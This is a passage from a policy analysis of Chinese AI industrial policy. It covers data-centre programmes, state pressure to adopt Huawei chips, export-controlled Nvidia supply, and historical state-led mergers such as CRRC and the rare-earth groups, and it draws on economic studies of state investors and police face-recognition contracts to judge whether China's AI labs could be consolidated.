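MERICS cites an April 2023 review of Chinese language models that found government-sponsored labs gave crucial support by pooling talent, funding and other resources. The evidence from Beijing fits that finding, but Zhipu existed before Wu Dao, and Tang's group might have found money and computing power elsewhere. Even without the academy, plenty of state money would have been involved, because Tsinghua is a public university.

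The Beijing academy's work reached the market because researchers could join or start companies, raise private money and take their ideas with them. A merged national lab whose staff could not easily leave might do equally good research, but it would lose that route to market.

Pooling was the exception. By May 2023 Chinese companies and labs had produced 79 large models, by MERICS's count. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a delegate to the country's main political advisory body, complained that this "battle of a hundred of models" spread computing power too thinly. He wanted the state to form teams like those in the Mao-era programme that built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. His complaint was reasonable, since many of the models were near-copies of foreign ones. But DeepSeek, a small lab, said it had trained V3, released in December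 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, so at least that model needed only a modest share of the country's chips.

### East Data, West Compute

In 2021 four national agencies, led by the NDRC, issued the plan behind "East Data, West Compute", according to the Jamestown Foundation. The plan was to build large data centres in the interior, connect them to the coast with fast cables and send them work that could tolerate a short delay. Most data centres were in eastern cities, while the west had cheap land and spare wind and solar power. In 2022 the east had 80% of the country's computing power and the west had 70% of its renewable energy, according to ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* (2026).

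The NDRC approved eight hubs containing ten data-centre clusters. A government plan, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, set a 2025 target of more than 300 exaflops of computing power nationwide, with 35% of it suited to AI. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second.

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the project had attracted 43.5 billion yuan in direct investment by 2024. That is enough to fund many buildings, but it is not a lot of money by the standards of AI in 2026. DeepSeek alone raised more than twice as much in its second funding round.

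Much of the computing power did not go west. ChinaTalk cites a 2025 ranking of provinces by a research institute under the industry ministry, in which the top three were Hebei, next to Beijing, and the coastal provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Four of the eight hubs were never remote, since they surround Beijing, Shanghai, the cities of the Pearl River Delta, and Chengdu and Chongqing. ChinaTalk concludes that officials mostly extended China's existing computing regions into the outskirts of rich cities.

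Companies were less willing to build data centres in the west than planners expected, because cheap electricity saves them relatively little. The NDRC had argued that electricity could make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, but operating costs are a small part of an AI data centre's total cost because the chips and the building are so expensive. ChinaTalk estimates that electricity accounts for only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt site over three years. A company that has spent heavily on chips will care more about having skilled technicians nearby than about cheap power.

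Local governments kept building AI computing centres anyway, and by late 2024 China had nearly 150 in operation and almost 400 more under construction or in planning, according to a state newspaper cited by ChinaTalk. The newspaper described one centre, more than 20 kilometres outside a western city, that cost over 30 million yuan a year to operate. Less than half of its rack space held servers, and those servers ran at under 30% of capacity. The centre is unnamed and is only one example, and nobody has published a reliable national figure for idle capacity. But state media had little reason to invent the problem, and The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* also attributes it to local governments competing with one another and building on speculation.

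The central government has responded with more coordination. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes a plan to link the data centres and sell their spare capacity. Peng Cheng Laboratory had already begun a smaller version, the China Computing Net, with Huawei. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, predicted that customers would one day buy computing power like electricity, without caring where it came from.

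Computing power is not interchangeable in the way electricity is. Programs written for Nvidia's chips depend on Nvidia's CUDA software and need rewriting before they can run on Huawei's. Some hubs in western China still have mostly ordinary processors, which are of little use for training AI. A lab that needs several thousand identical chips for three months cannot assemble them from spare capacity in forty data centres.

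In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with China Mobile and China Telecom running most of them (Bloomberg Law, *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout*, 2026). The aim was a single connected grid by 2028, with local suppliers such as Huawei providing at least 80% of the technology, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026).

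The research firm Trivium China points out in *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials gave the same figure in January 2025 as a projection of total investment. It calls the sum "peanuts". The plan may serve the power industry as much as the labs. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants data centres to use up surplus renewable power.

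The state has got data centres built quickly, but it has been much less successful at equipping them with the right chips and persuading companies to use them. This limits how far officials could direct the labs through a national computing network.

### Pressure to use Chinese chips

The state finances chipmakers through a national investment fund and has also put pressure on their customers. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported that August. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The company delayed the model and went back to Nvidia for training, but kept Huawei's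 chips for inference (running a finished model for users), according to TrendForce (2025). Both accounts repeat the Financial Times report, which relied on anonymous sources, so they don't independently confirm it.

The split between training and inference makes technical sense. In training, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a fault in a few of them can stop the whole run. Inference consists of many separate requests, each of which a small group of chips can handle. If a chip fails, the system can send the request to other chips.

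In the same months officials began to discourage purchases from Nvidia. They required a security review of its chips and urged companies to buy Chinese ones during the review, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* (2025), from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In September 2025 the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported.

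Chinese chipmakers were already doing well. Cambricon, a rival of Huawei, made a profit of 1.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, after a loss of 533 million a year earlier. *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (Yeo and Li, 2025) links the demand to Beijing's encouragement. But American export controls had also been pushing customers toward Chinese chips since 2022, so we cannot tell from the profits how much Beijing's encouragement achieved by itself.

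The H200 is the clearest example of Beijing choosing to limit chip supply. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell this fairly powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, but the Chinese government held back the shipments. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August 2026 under case-by-case import licences, and each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

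About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong by November, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. In mainland China, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan.

In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give Chinese chips priority for inference. That is roughly the arrangement DeepSeek had fallen back on a year earlier, so the government seems to have adjusted its policy to what Huawei's chips could do. Import licences also let officials favour one lab over another, but several companies received similar quantities, which looks more like rationing than an attempt to pick a winner.

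ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still want American chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that they had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards. Those orders may be hard to fill, because by 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

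Some labs also seem to have obtained Nvidia chips that the US government does not allow them to buy. At the start of training, software fills a model with random numbers, and the exact pattern depends partly on the chip. Will DePue recovered traces of these patterns from published weights and described the results in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which Unemployment Labs published in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China.

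The method was right in all 24 cases where developers had named their hardware. It shows which chips created a model's starting values. This suggests but doesn't prove that the same chips did the training, and the method cannot show whether they were in China. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent matched an older generation of Nvidia chips. Meituan was the exception. It says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on a different type of AI chip, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia in that model's weights. More than a year after officials pressed DeepSeek to change suppliers, most leading labs apparently still relied on Nvidia for training.

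DeepSeek has its own reasons to move to Huawei's technology. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that Huawei has no frontier lab to prove its chips on and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, so each supplies what the other lacks. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027, and mention internal and external pressure to build a fully Chinese system.

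Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* (2026). Given American export controls, DeepSeek might well have reached that view without advice from officials. The advice probably led it to try sooner and may have set it back several months in 2025, but it also gave Huawei's engineers early experience with a demanding customer.

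DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The target is 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026).

Inference is further along. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic. Over two hours, users typically waited about 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The figures are DeepSeek's own, and the wait was shorter because most of the text the system read was already cached. The same code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek is not tied to Huawei.

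## State-led mergers and crackdowns in other Chinese industries

Beijing has merged rival companies in other industries, and between 2020 and 2022 it punished the internet firms that own several of today's AI labs. Officials also like to cite an older case, the programme that gave China nuclear weapons. These cases are the closest thing to evidence about what merging the labs would involve, but some are poor matches for AI.

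### CRRC and the end of a deliberate rivalry

In 2000 the Chinese government began splitting its single state train maker into two companies, CNR and CSR, so that they would compete, but the competition was wasteful. *Heading Off Track* (2021), a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank that is very critical of Chinese industrial policy, says both companies built factories in Chinese cities before winning any orders there, until the central government banned the practice. In a 2011 bid for a Turkish contract, CNR offered rail cars at $1.2 million each and CSR at $2 million. CSR had to cut its price, and a South Korean company won the order anyway.

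SASAC, the agency that holds the central government's companies, said in September 2014 that it might merge the two state-owned train makers, CNR and CSR. Managers at both companies reportedly opposed the idea (Viard, *Railroaded?*, 2014). An official at SASAC's research centre told Beijing Review (2014) that the merger was an attempt to promote Chinese high-speed trains abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the merger, and shares in the new company, CRRC, began trading on 8 June 2015 (SASAC, *CRRC Corporation Limited*, 2016). The process took about nine months and produced a company with 46 subsidiaries and nearly 187,000 employees.

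Making them work as one company took much longer. Caixin's *China Rail Giant Punishes Unit for Global Misconduct* (2016) reported that CRRC punished its Zhuzhou subsidiary in late 2016 for bidding at a loss abroad and breaking promises to customers. Headquarters then began deciding which subsidiary could bid for each foreign contract. An employee at another subsidiary said this stopped the infighting but reduced CRRC's chances of winning, according to Caixin's *Top Train Maker CRRC Will Miss Foreign Sales Target* (2017).

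Caixin's *Train Giant CRRC’s Overseas Drive Derails* (2017) reported that CRRC won $8.1 billion in foreign orders in 2016, 40% more than the year before, but expected at most $4.5 billion in 2017, half its target. Company sources blamed internal disputes, stronger rivals, foreign protectionism and a target that was too high. In 2025 foreign orders came to about 65 billion yuan (CRRC, 2026), or roughly $9 billion, the company's target for 2017. State backing has also become a handicap in some markets. According to Xu and Bermingham's *China’s CRRC drops bid for Lisbon metro deal*, CRRC lost its part in a Lisbon metro contract in 2026 after the European Commission found that subsidies had let it underbid rivals.

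High-speed train prices fell after China's only two manufacturers merged to form CRRC, although textbooks predict that such a merger raises prices. They fell because there was also only one big buyer, the state railway operator, which paid 200 million yuan for a train in 2010 and 170 million in 2015. Caixin's *Price Dispute Shows How China’s High-Speed Train Market Has Gone Off the Rails* (2017) reports that two years after the merger, the operator was demanding the new Fuxing model for as little as 130 million, even though CRRC said it cost more to build than its predecessor. CRRC also let four of its subsidiaries compete for the operator's orders, which preserved some of the old rivalry.

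The merger's effect on innovation is harder to determine. ITIF counted 10 European railway patents for CRRC between 2011 and 2017, against 139 for Alstom and Bombardier together, but most of those years came before the merger, and CRRC sold little in Europe. In 2025, CRRC spent 6.65% of its revenue on research and development, within the 5 to 10% range ITIF gives for high-speed rail companies. Its next train, the CR450, reached new speeds in testing that year. The merger didn't stop CRRC from developing trains, but it's unclear whether two separate companies would have developed better ones.

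### Rare earths: a merger that took more than a decade

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements, and most of their economic value lies in the strong magnets used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China has dominated their production since the 1990s, but for much of that time its private producers undercut one another and kept world prices low. Beijing tried export quotas in 2009 and lost a case over them at the World Trade Organization in 2014. It then limited output and merged producers, first combining many of them into six state groups, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Rare Earth Metals Consolidation and Market Power* (2022).

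The largest merger came in December 2021 and created China Rare Earth Group, which had about 30% of the country's output. Formally, the companies proposed the merger and the State Council approved it, according to the International Energy Agency's *SASAC announcement on the establishment of China Rare Earth Group* (2022). SASAC took 31.2% and three existing state groups took 20.3% each, S&P Global (2021) reported. One of the three belonged to the city of Ganzhou, in the mining region of Jiangxi, and the new group put its headquarters in the city. A city that had courted an AI lab might expect a similar deal. By 2024 only two groups were eligible for production quotas, down from six in earlier years, according to Mining Technology.

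If the aim was high prices, the results are mixed. Prices were already climbing before the 2021 merger. The price of the main magnet material peaked in early 2022, then fell by roughly two thirds over the next two years as Beijing raised quotas and demand weakened. Fear of Chinese control had also encouraged mining elsewhere. China's share of world production fell from 80% in 2017 to 60% in 2021, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, which cites American government figures.

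The central government's control over rare earths has grown a great deal. Under rules issued in August 2025, three central ministries set each company's annual limit. Provincial governments used to divide up the quotas but now only receive a copy. Companies must record production and sales on a national tracking platform, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Rare Earth Regulation Shifts From Decentralized Planning to Centralized Control*. Such a system would have been hard to run with hundreds of small mines, some of them illegal.

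Beijing also used its position abroad, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of the elements. Exports of the heavier rare earths fell, especially to Japan and the United States, but magnet exports for the whole year were hardly affected, according to Sanderson (2026) in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*. S&P Global reports instead that exports of both dropped sharply and had not recovered by mid-2026. Sanderson's account of the magnets is somewhat more convincing because it draws on Chinese customs data for the full year.

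We can't learn much about innovation from any of this, partly because the state merged only the mines and the plants that separate the metals. China still has many magnet makers, many of them private, and they capture more of the value. The equivalent in AI would be to put the data centres under one or two state companies and leave the labs to compete for time on them.

### The Big Fund and the chip industry

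In the chip industry, the state mostly bought minority stakes and left the companies separate. It invested mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, commonly called the Big Fund. This is a government guidance fund, which puts public money into chosen industries, often alongside private money. Asia Society's *China’s Big Fund 3.0* and China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* describe how the fund's aims have changed.

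| Round | Money raised | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | Large chip factories and a broad base of Chinese suppliers |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | More specialised links, such as etching machines and testing equipment |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chokepoints, with more cautious investing |

The third round was slightly larger than the first two combined. Its 19 investors are all state-owned, and the finance ministry leads them, according to Caixin (2024).

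TrendForce reports that the first round backed 23 companies in 75 projects, and several of those companies are now important. SMIC is China's most advanced contract chipmaker and produces processors for Huawei. YMTC makes memory chips that compete with those of Samsung and Micron, and NAURA builds chipmaking equipment. Without SMIC, officials could hardly have pressed DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips in 2025. The attempt failed, which shows how far the industry still had to go after a decade of subsidy.

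In the summer of 2022, the Party's discipline inspectors announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the fund's former president, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its money. At least five senior people connected to the fund came under investigation within a month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe*.

Inspectors also investigated Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, YMTC's parent company at the time. Zhao had bought chip companies with borrowed money until Unigroup defaulted on its bonds in late 2020. A court supervised the group's restructuring, new state-backed owners took over, and YMTC kept making chips. In 2025 another court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

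The most notorious failure, Wuhan Hongxin, was backed by a Wuhan district government rather than by the Big Fund. The company promised a chip factory costing more than 100 billion yuan and hired a famous engineer from Taiwan's chip industry, but collapsed in 2020 without making any commercial chips. The South China Morning Post noted in *China’s state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* that provinces across China had also started chip ventures in response to Beijing's push.

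The fund's record includes strong companies, theft and waste. We don't know how the industry would have developed without it, partly because American export controls gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to buy from local suppliers at about the same time as the money arrived. Dividing the money among many separate companies probably helped, since Unigroup's collapse did not bring down SMIC or NAURA. If Zhao had run a single national chip company, its collapse would have done much more damage.

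### The campaign against internet platforms, 2020 to 2022

The state was hardest on private firms in its campaign against the internet companies, the same companies that now build AI. The campaign began with Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay. Ant was about to sell some $37 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech criticising financial regulators and comparing Chinese banks to pawnshops. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. Regulators had a real worry about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but left nearly all the risk with banks. But because of the timing, most founders believed the speech had triggered the suspension.

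The next blows came from several different agencies.

- In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites.
- In July 2021 the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after its shares began trading in New York, and then had its app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. A month later the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws.
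- Also in July 2021, the government barred companies that tutor children in school subjects from making a profit, which wiped out most of a large industry in a few weeks.

That same month the market regulator blocked Tencent's plan to merge China's two biggest video game streaming sites, Huya and DouYu. Beijing was attacking private concentrations of power, and both the Alibaba fine and the Tencent decision kept markets more competitive. This weakens the case for treating the campaign as a precedent for a merger of AI labs.

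Golden shares, officially called "special management shares", lasted longer than the fines. They are small state holdings, often 1%, that carry a board seat or a veto. In April 2021, an investor owned by three state bodies, including a fund set up by the CAC, took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary. In January 2023, a company under the same fund took 1% of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary in Guangzhou. Both subsidiaries deal with what the public reads and watches, so the shares look like a tool for controlling content. No public evidence suggests that the state's directors have interfered in model training, although a board seat would let them see a good deal of it.

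Investors reacted badly, and Alibaba's shares in New York lost about four fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Venture capital firms found it much harder to raise money. The number of start-ups founded each year appeared to fall by 98%, from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, according to figures from the data firm IT Juzi that Fortune (2024) cited from the Financial Times.

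The start-up figures are unreliable. Yicai's *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* reports that IT Juzi's founder and others in the industry disputed them. The firm's chief executive said they did not cover all start-ups. Databases of this kind also tend to add young companies when they raise money or attract press, so counts for recent years start too low and rise later.

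Even a real decline would have had several causes. *No, the Chinese Start-Up World Is Not Collapsing* (Fu, 2021) notes that Chinese funds had struggled to raise money since at least 2018, two years before the Ant decision. Pandemic lockdowns, higher American interest rates and Washington's growing hostility to investment in Chinese technology followed. Founders and investors had also watched regulators close off the two usual ways of cashing out, selling shares abroad and selling the company to Alibaba or Tencent, so the campaign probably made things worse, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

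Yan Junjie founded MiniMax in late 2021, in the middle of the campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, when very few companies were started in China, according to IT Juzi's numbers. A count of new companies doesn't measure their quality, and a few very good ones can matter more to AI than 50,000 ordinary ones.

The leadership changed its tone as the economy weakened. In April 2022 the Politburo promised to support the "healthy development" of internet platforms. Regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023, which closed most of the case against Ant, but Ma had already given up control of the company. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited leading entrepreneurs to a televised meeting in Beijing. Ma sat in the front row, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also attended. The law protecting private companies took effect three months later.

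This turn fits the cycle that Singer and Sheehan describe. It is a mixed precedent for the labs. Beijing retreated once it saw the damage, but that took well over a year, and the tutoring companies never got their business back.

### The bomb, the missile and the satellite

When Chinese officials argue for concentrating national effort, they cite "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and first satellite. In 2023, Zhang Yunquan had this programme in mind as a template for developing large language models.

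Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. The Soviet Union agreed to help in 1957, then refused to hand over a sample weapon and withdrew its experts in 1960. China carried on alone through a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In 1962 the Party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, with seven vice-premiers among its members. The commission could order any ministry, factory or institute to supply people and materials. China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970.

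This was fast for so poor a country, and the central commission deserves part of the credit, because many of the parts came from factories that would otherwise have had no reason to cooperate. But the programme was less unified than is often assumed. For several years two separate groups of physicists worked on the theory of the hydrogen bomb, one at the weapons institute and one at the Institute of Atomic Energy. Their leaders combined them only in 1965, and the central idea came later that year from Yu Min, who had been in the Institute of Atomic Energy group.

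Officials also choose an example that they already know succeeded. The same political system built an airliner, the Y-10, which flew in 1980 but never entered service because no airline wanted it and the government stopped paying. A weapons programme has one customer, the government, which will accept almost any cost, while an AI developer needs millions of users, or at least enough paying ones to fund its next model.

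### Testing the comparison with AI

How well these cases apply to AI depends first on whether people knew in advance what they were trying to make. Chinese physicists in 1955 knew that an atomic bomb would work, since the Americans had used two. CRRC's engineers had foreign trains to study, and SMIC has mostly followed a path that Taiwanese and Korean companies took first. When the goal is known in advance, a central planner can divide up the work and assign it.

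Some AI work is like this. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before it answered, Chinese labs knew what to aim for. DeepSeek and Moonshot both presented such models on 20 January 2025, as separate companies. Moving a lab's software to Huawei's chips is also a well-defined task. Finding the next big improvement is different, because nobody can say beforehand which of the competing ideas will work, and a single management would have to choose a few to pursue. The hydrogen bomb fell in between, since the physicists knew it was possible but not how to build it, and the second group proved useful in that case.

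The outcome of a merger also depends on whether the industry's valuable assets can leave. Mines and train factories can't, so CRRC's workshops kept running even though its subsidiaries resented headquarters. Chips and data centres are like mines in this respect, but much of the value in AI lies in a few hundred researchers whom rival labs are eager to hire.

The nuclear programme also depended on mobile experts, many of them trained in the United States or Europe, such as the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. In Mao's China they had no other employer and no way to leave, and most also believed deeply in the cause. The exit bans described earlier could recreate part of this by keeping AI engineers in the country, but the bans cannot make a resentful engineer work weekends. If all the labs belonged to one organisation, an engineer whose bosses disliked an idea would also have nowhere else in China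 to take it.

The cases also differ in how much China had to keep up with foreign rivals. CRRC earned about 91% of its revenue at home in 2017, according to ITIF, in a market largely closed to foreigners, so it could withstand a bad year abroad. China led in rare earths and could take more than ten years to complete its mergers. The nuclear programme was far behind its rivals but didn't need to overtake them, because even a small arsenal would deter an attack. Chips are the closest match to AI in this respect, since foreign competitors keep improving, and they are also the case where the largest gap with those competitors remains after a decade of state funding.

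Two years of contract disputes caused by a reorganisation is an annoyance for a train maker, but two years is a very long time in AI. As recently as early December 2024, DeepSeek had released neither V3 nor R1, and few people outside the industry had heard of it.

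## What statistics and experiments show about state money in Chinese technology

Histories of single industries can't separate the effect of state money from everything else happening at the time. Economists have tried to do this in two careful studies, one of how Chinese fund managers feel about state investors and one of what happens to AI companies that work for the police. Both use data from before ChatGPT, so their results may not apply to a lab like DeepSeek. The evidence about the labs themselves is simpler and consists of a public register of AI services and reports of who invested in which company.

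### How fund managers rate state investors

Venture capital and private equity funds buy stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange. A fund manager chooses the companies, and outside investors, called limited partners, supply most of the money. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) matched 7,974 limited partners in China and 6,308 fund managers to company registration data for 2015 to 2019. About half of the limited partners had a state owner, and these invested roughly six times as much on average as the private ones. Fund managers with a state owner reported average annual returns of 23%, compared with 31% for private managers.

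Such figures don't show what managers prefer, because a manager might take state money only because state investors have more of it. So in late 2019 the three economists ran an experiment with Zero2IPO, a company that collects data on Chinese funds and introduces managers to investors. In the experiment, 688 managers each rated 20 invented investors on a scale from 1 to 10. A program assembled the profiles from random pieces of text about the investor's size, age, location and government ties, so on average the state-linked investors differed from the private ones only in those ties. The economists told managers to assume that each investor already wanted to work with them. Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce managers to real investors, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

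| Comparison | Effect of a government tie on the rating |
|---|---|
| All managers, any government tie | −0.114 |
| Tie to the central government | −0.327 |
| Tie to a provincial government | −0.112 |
| Tie to a local government | +0.105 (could be chance) |
| Private managers only, any tie | −0.173 |
| State-linked managers only, any tie | +0.016 (could be chance) |

The average dislike of government ties is real but small relative to the ratings, which averaged 6.4 and typically varied by about 2 points. Colonnelli and colleagues compared this dislike with managers' liking for large investors, and estimate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid a government tie. The same calculation gives only a little over $40 million in their stricter analysis, which allows for some managers rating every investor higher, so the finding that managers dislike government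 ties is more reliable than the dollar amount.

The differences between levels of government matter more for the AI labs. Managers disliked ties to the central government most and didn't mind local ones. All of the dislike came from private managers, and it was strongest among the best performers among them. The gap between private and state-linked managers is less certain, because in the stricter analysis it could be due to chance.

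To find out why managers felt this way, the economists surveyed 361 of them again in 2021. The most common complaint was that state investors interfered in investment decisions after providing the money, and the main attraction was support from local government. Managers chose these answers from a list, which can influence what people say. But when Zero2IPO asked an open question in 2019 about how to improve matching with state investors, nearly three quarters of the 127 usable answers also mentioned interference.

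This gives another explanation for why state investors in China put a disproportionate share of their money into state-linked managers. Some of it may be favouritism, but the best private managers may also be turning state investors away. Stanford SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* concludes that the state may be unable to attract the best firms to pursue its goals.

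Investors took almost the opposite view. In a parallel experiment, 312 of them rated invented fund managers, and they scored managers who already had government investors about 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any characteristic. State money can therefore deter fund managers while attracting other investors. One possible reason is that a state investor brings a fund opportunities but keeps a large share of the benefit.

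The managers who answered were larger and more successful than most, so they probably needed the state's help less. Their dislike of state money didn't keep it out of the market. If half the investors were state-linked and each invested six times as much as a private one, the state-linked half supplied roughly 85% of the money even before 2020. State-linked investors supplied more than 90% of private equity capital in 2022, up from 79% the year before, according to China Money Network's *Beijing’s Growing Influence in Tech Investments Reshapes China’s Innovation Landscape* (2026), a summary of Chen's *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026). A lab that Tencent wants to fund can be selective about its investors, which most managers can't.

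### Police contracts and face recognition

The state is also a customer. Face recognition software is trained on enormous numbers of face pictures, and the Chinese police have more of these than any company. A company that works for the police can gain access to them. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company might then reuse the trained software in a product for shops. But police work occupies engineers who could have been writing that product.

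In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested which effect was larger. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and found 1,095 of them in a search of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They used the industry ministry's software register to count new products and trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

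The economists compared two groups of companies that had won police contracts. One group worked for police in places with many surveillance cameras per person, and the other for police in places with few. Both groups got the money, reputation and connections that a contract brings, but the first probably got much more data. Comparing companies with and without police contracts would have mixed the effect of the data with the effects of those other benefits.

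The calculation has three steps.

1. Three years after their first contract, companies in places with few cameras had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, after allowing for growth across the industry.
2. Companies in places with many cameras had released about 7.7 more.
3. The difference, about 1.9 products, is the estimated effect of the extra data. It amounts to roughly 20% of what the companies had produced before their contracts.

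The companies with more data also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so police work did not crowd out commercial work.

The police did not award contracts at random. Companies that won contracts in places with many cameras tended to be older and had already produced more software than companies that won them elsewhere. But the two groups had released products at similar rates before the contracts, and the result held when the economists counted only major releases or adjusted for the companies' earlier strength.

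The study is weaker in how it sorted products. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly in only about 72% of test cases, so the commercial count may include some government products. The result held when the economists kept only the products classified with higher confidence. A product count is also little evidence of how good the products were or whether anyone bought them.

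Government ties helped companies in this study but repelled managers in the study of fund managers. This may be because an investor can stay for years and develop opinions about strategy, while a customer's involvement can end with the contract. The level of government may also matter, since the police contracts came from city-level governments and fund managers had no objection to local government investors. Both results are compatible with the state being useful to companies locally and less welcome when the central government is involved. That is a bad sign for consolidation, which would presumably come from the central government, but neither study looked at a merger or at officials giving a company orders.

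The face recognition result probably applies poorly to frontier models. Language models learn mainly from text, code and practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Beraja and colleagues quote Li Keqiang, then China's premier, as saying that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. Much of that data, such as tax records or street footage, would not make a chatbot better at mathematics. Medical, court or factory records may be more useful, though mostly for specialised products.

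State demand for AI may also do harm that product counts would not show. In the working paper *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) used a theoretical model to argue that a surveillance state's demand for AI can promote growth while also distorting innovation and drawing resources away from other work. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu are consistent with this, since they did well when the police were buying but later fell behind in language models. But three companies are a small sample, and all three were also under American sanctions.

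A similar study of frontier labs would be nearly impossible. The face recognition study compared 387 companies with 532 others, but China has only about seven leading labs, and anything that happens to one of them could have many explanations.

### Counting the developers

The filing system for public AI services gives outsiders a rough count of China's AI services. Another 446 services completed filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local regulators had also registered 435 applications that run on models filed by others.

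Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, first published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, examines more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. It builds partly on an earlier study of the same system, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Qian's total is much higher than the official one because it includes a separate register of "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate text, pictures, video or sound. A large company can have many entries in that register, one for each tool.

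Neither total measures the number of AI labs, because a company can lightly retrain a free model from Alibaba and file the result as its own. This makes the industry look bigger than it is. The register also undercounts models, since it lists families and mostly ignores new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry. It also omits models for the army, for a company's internal use or for customers abroad. The register is therefore good evidence of how many organisations offer AI to the Chinese public, but not of which ones are ahead.

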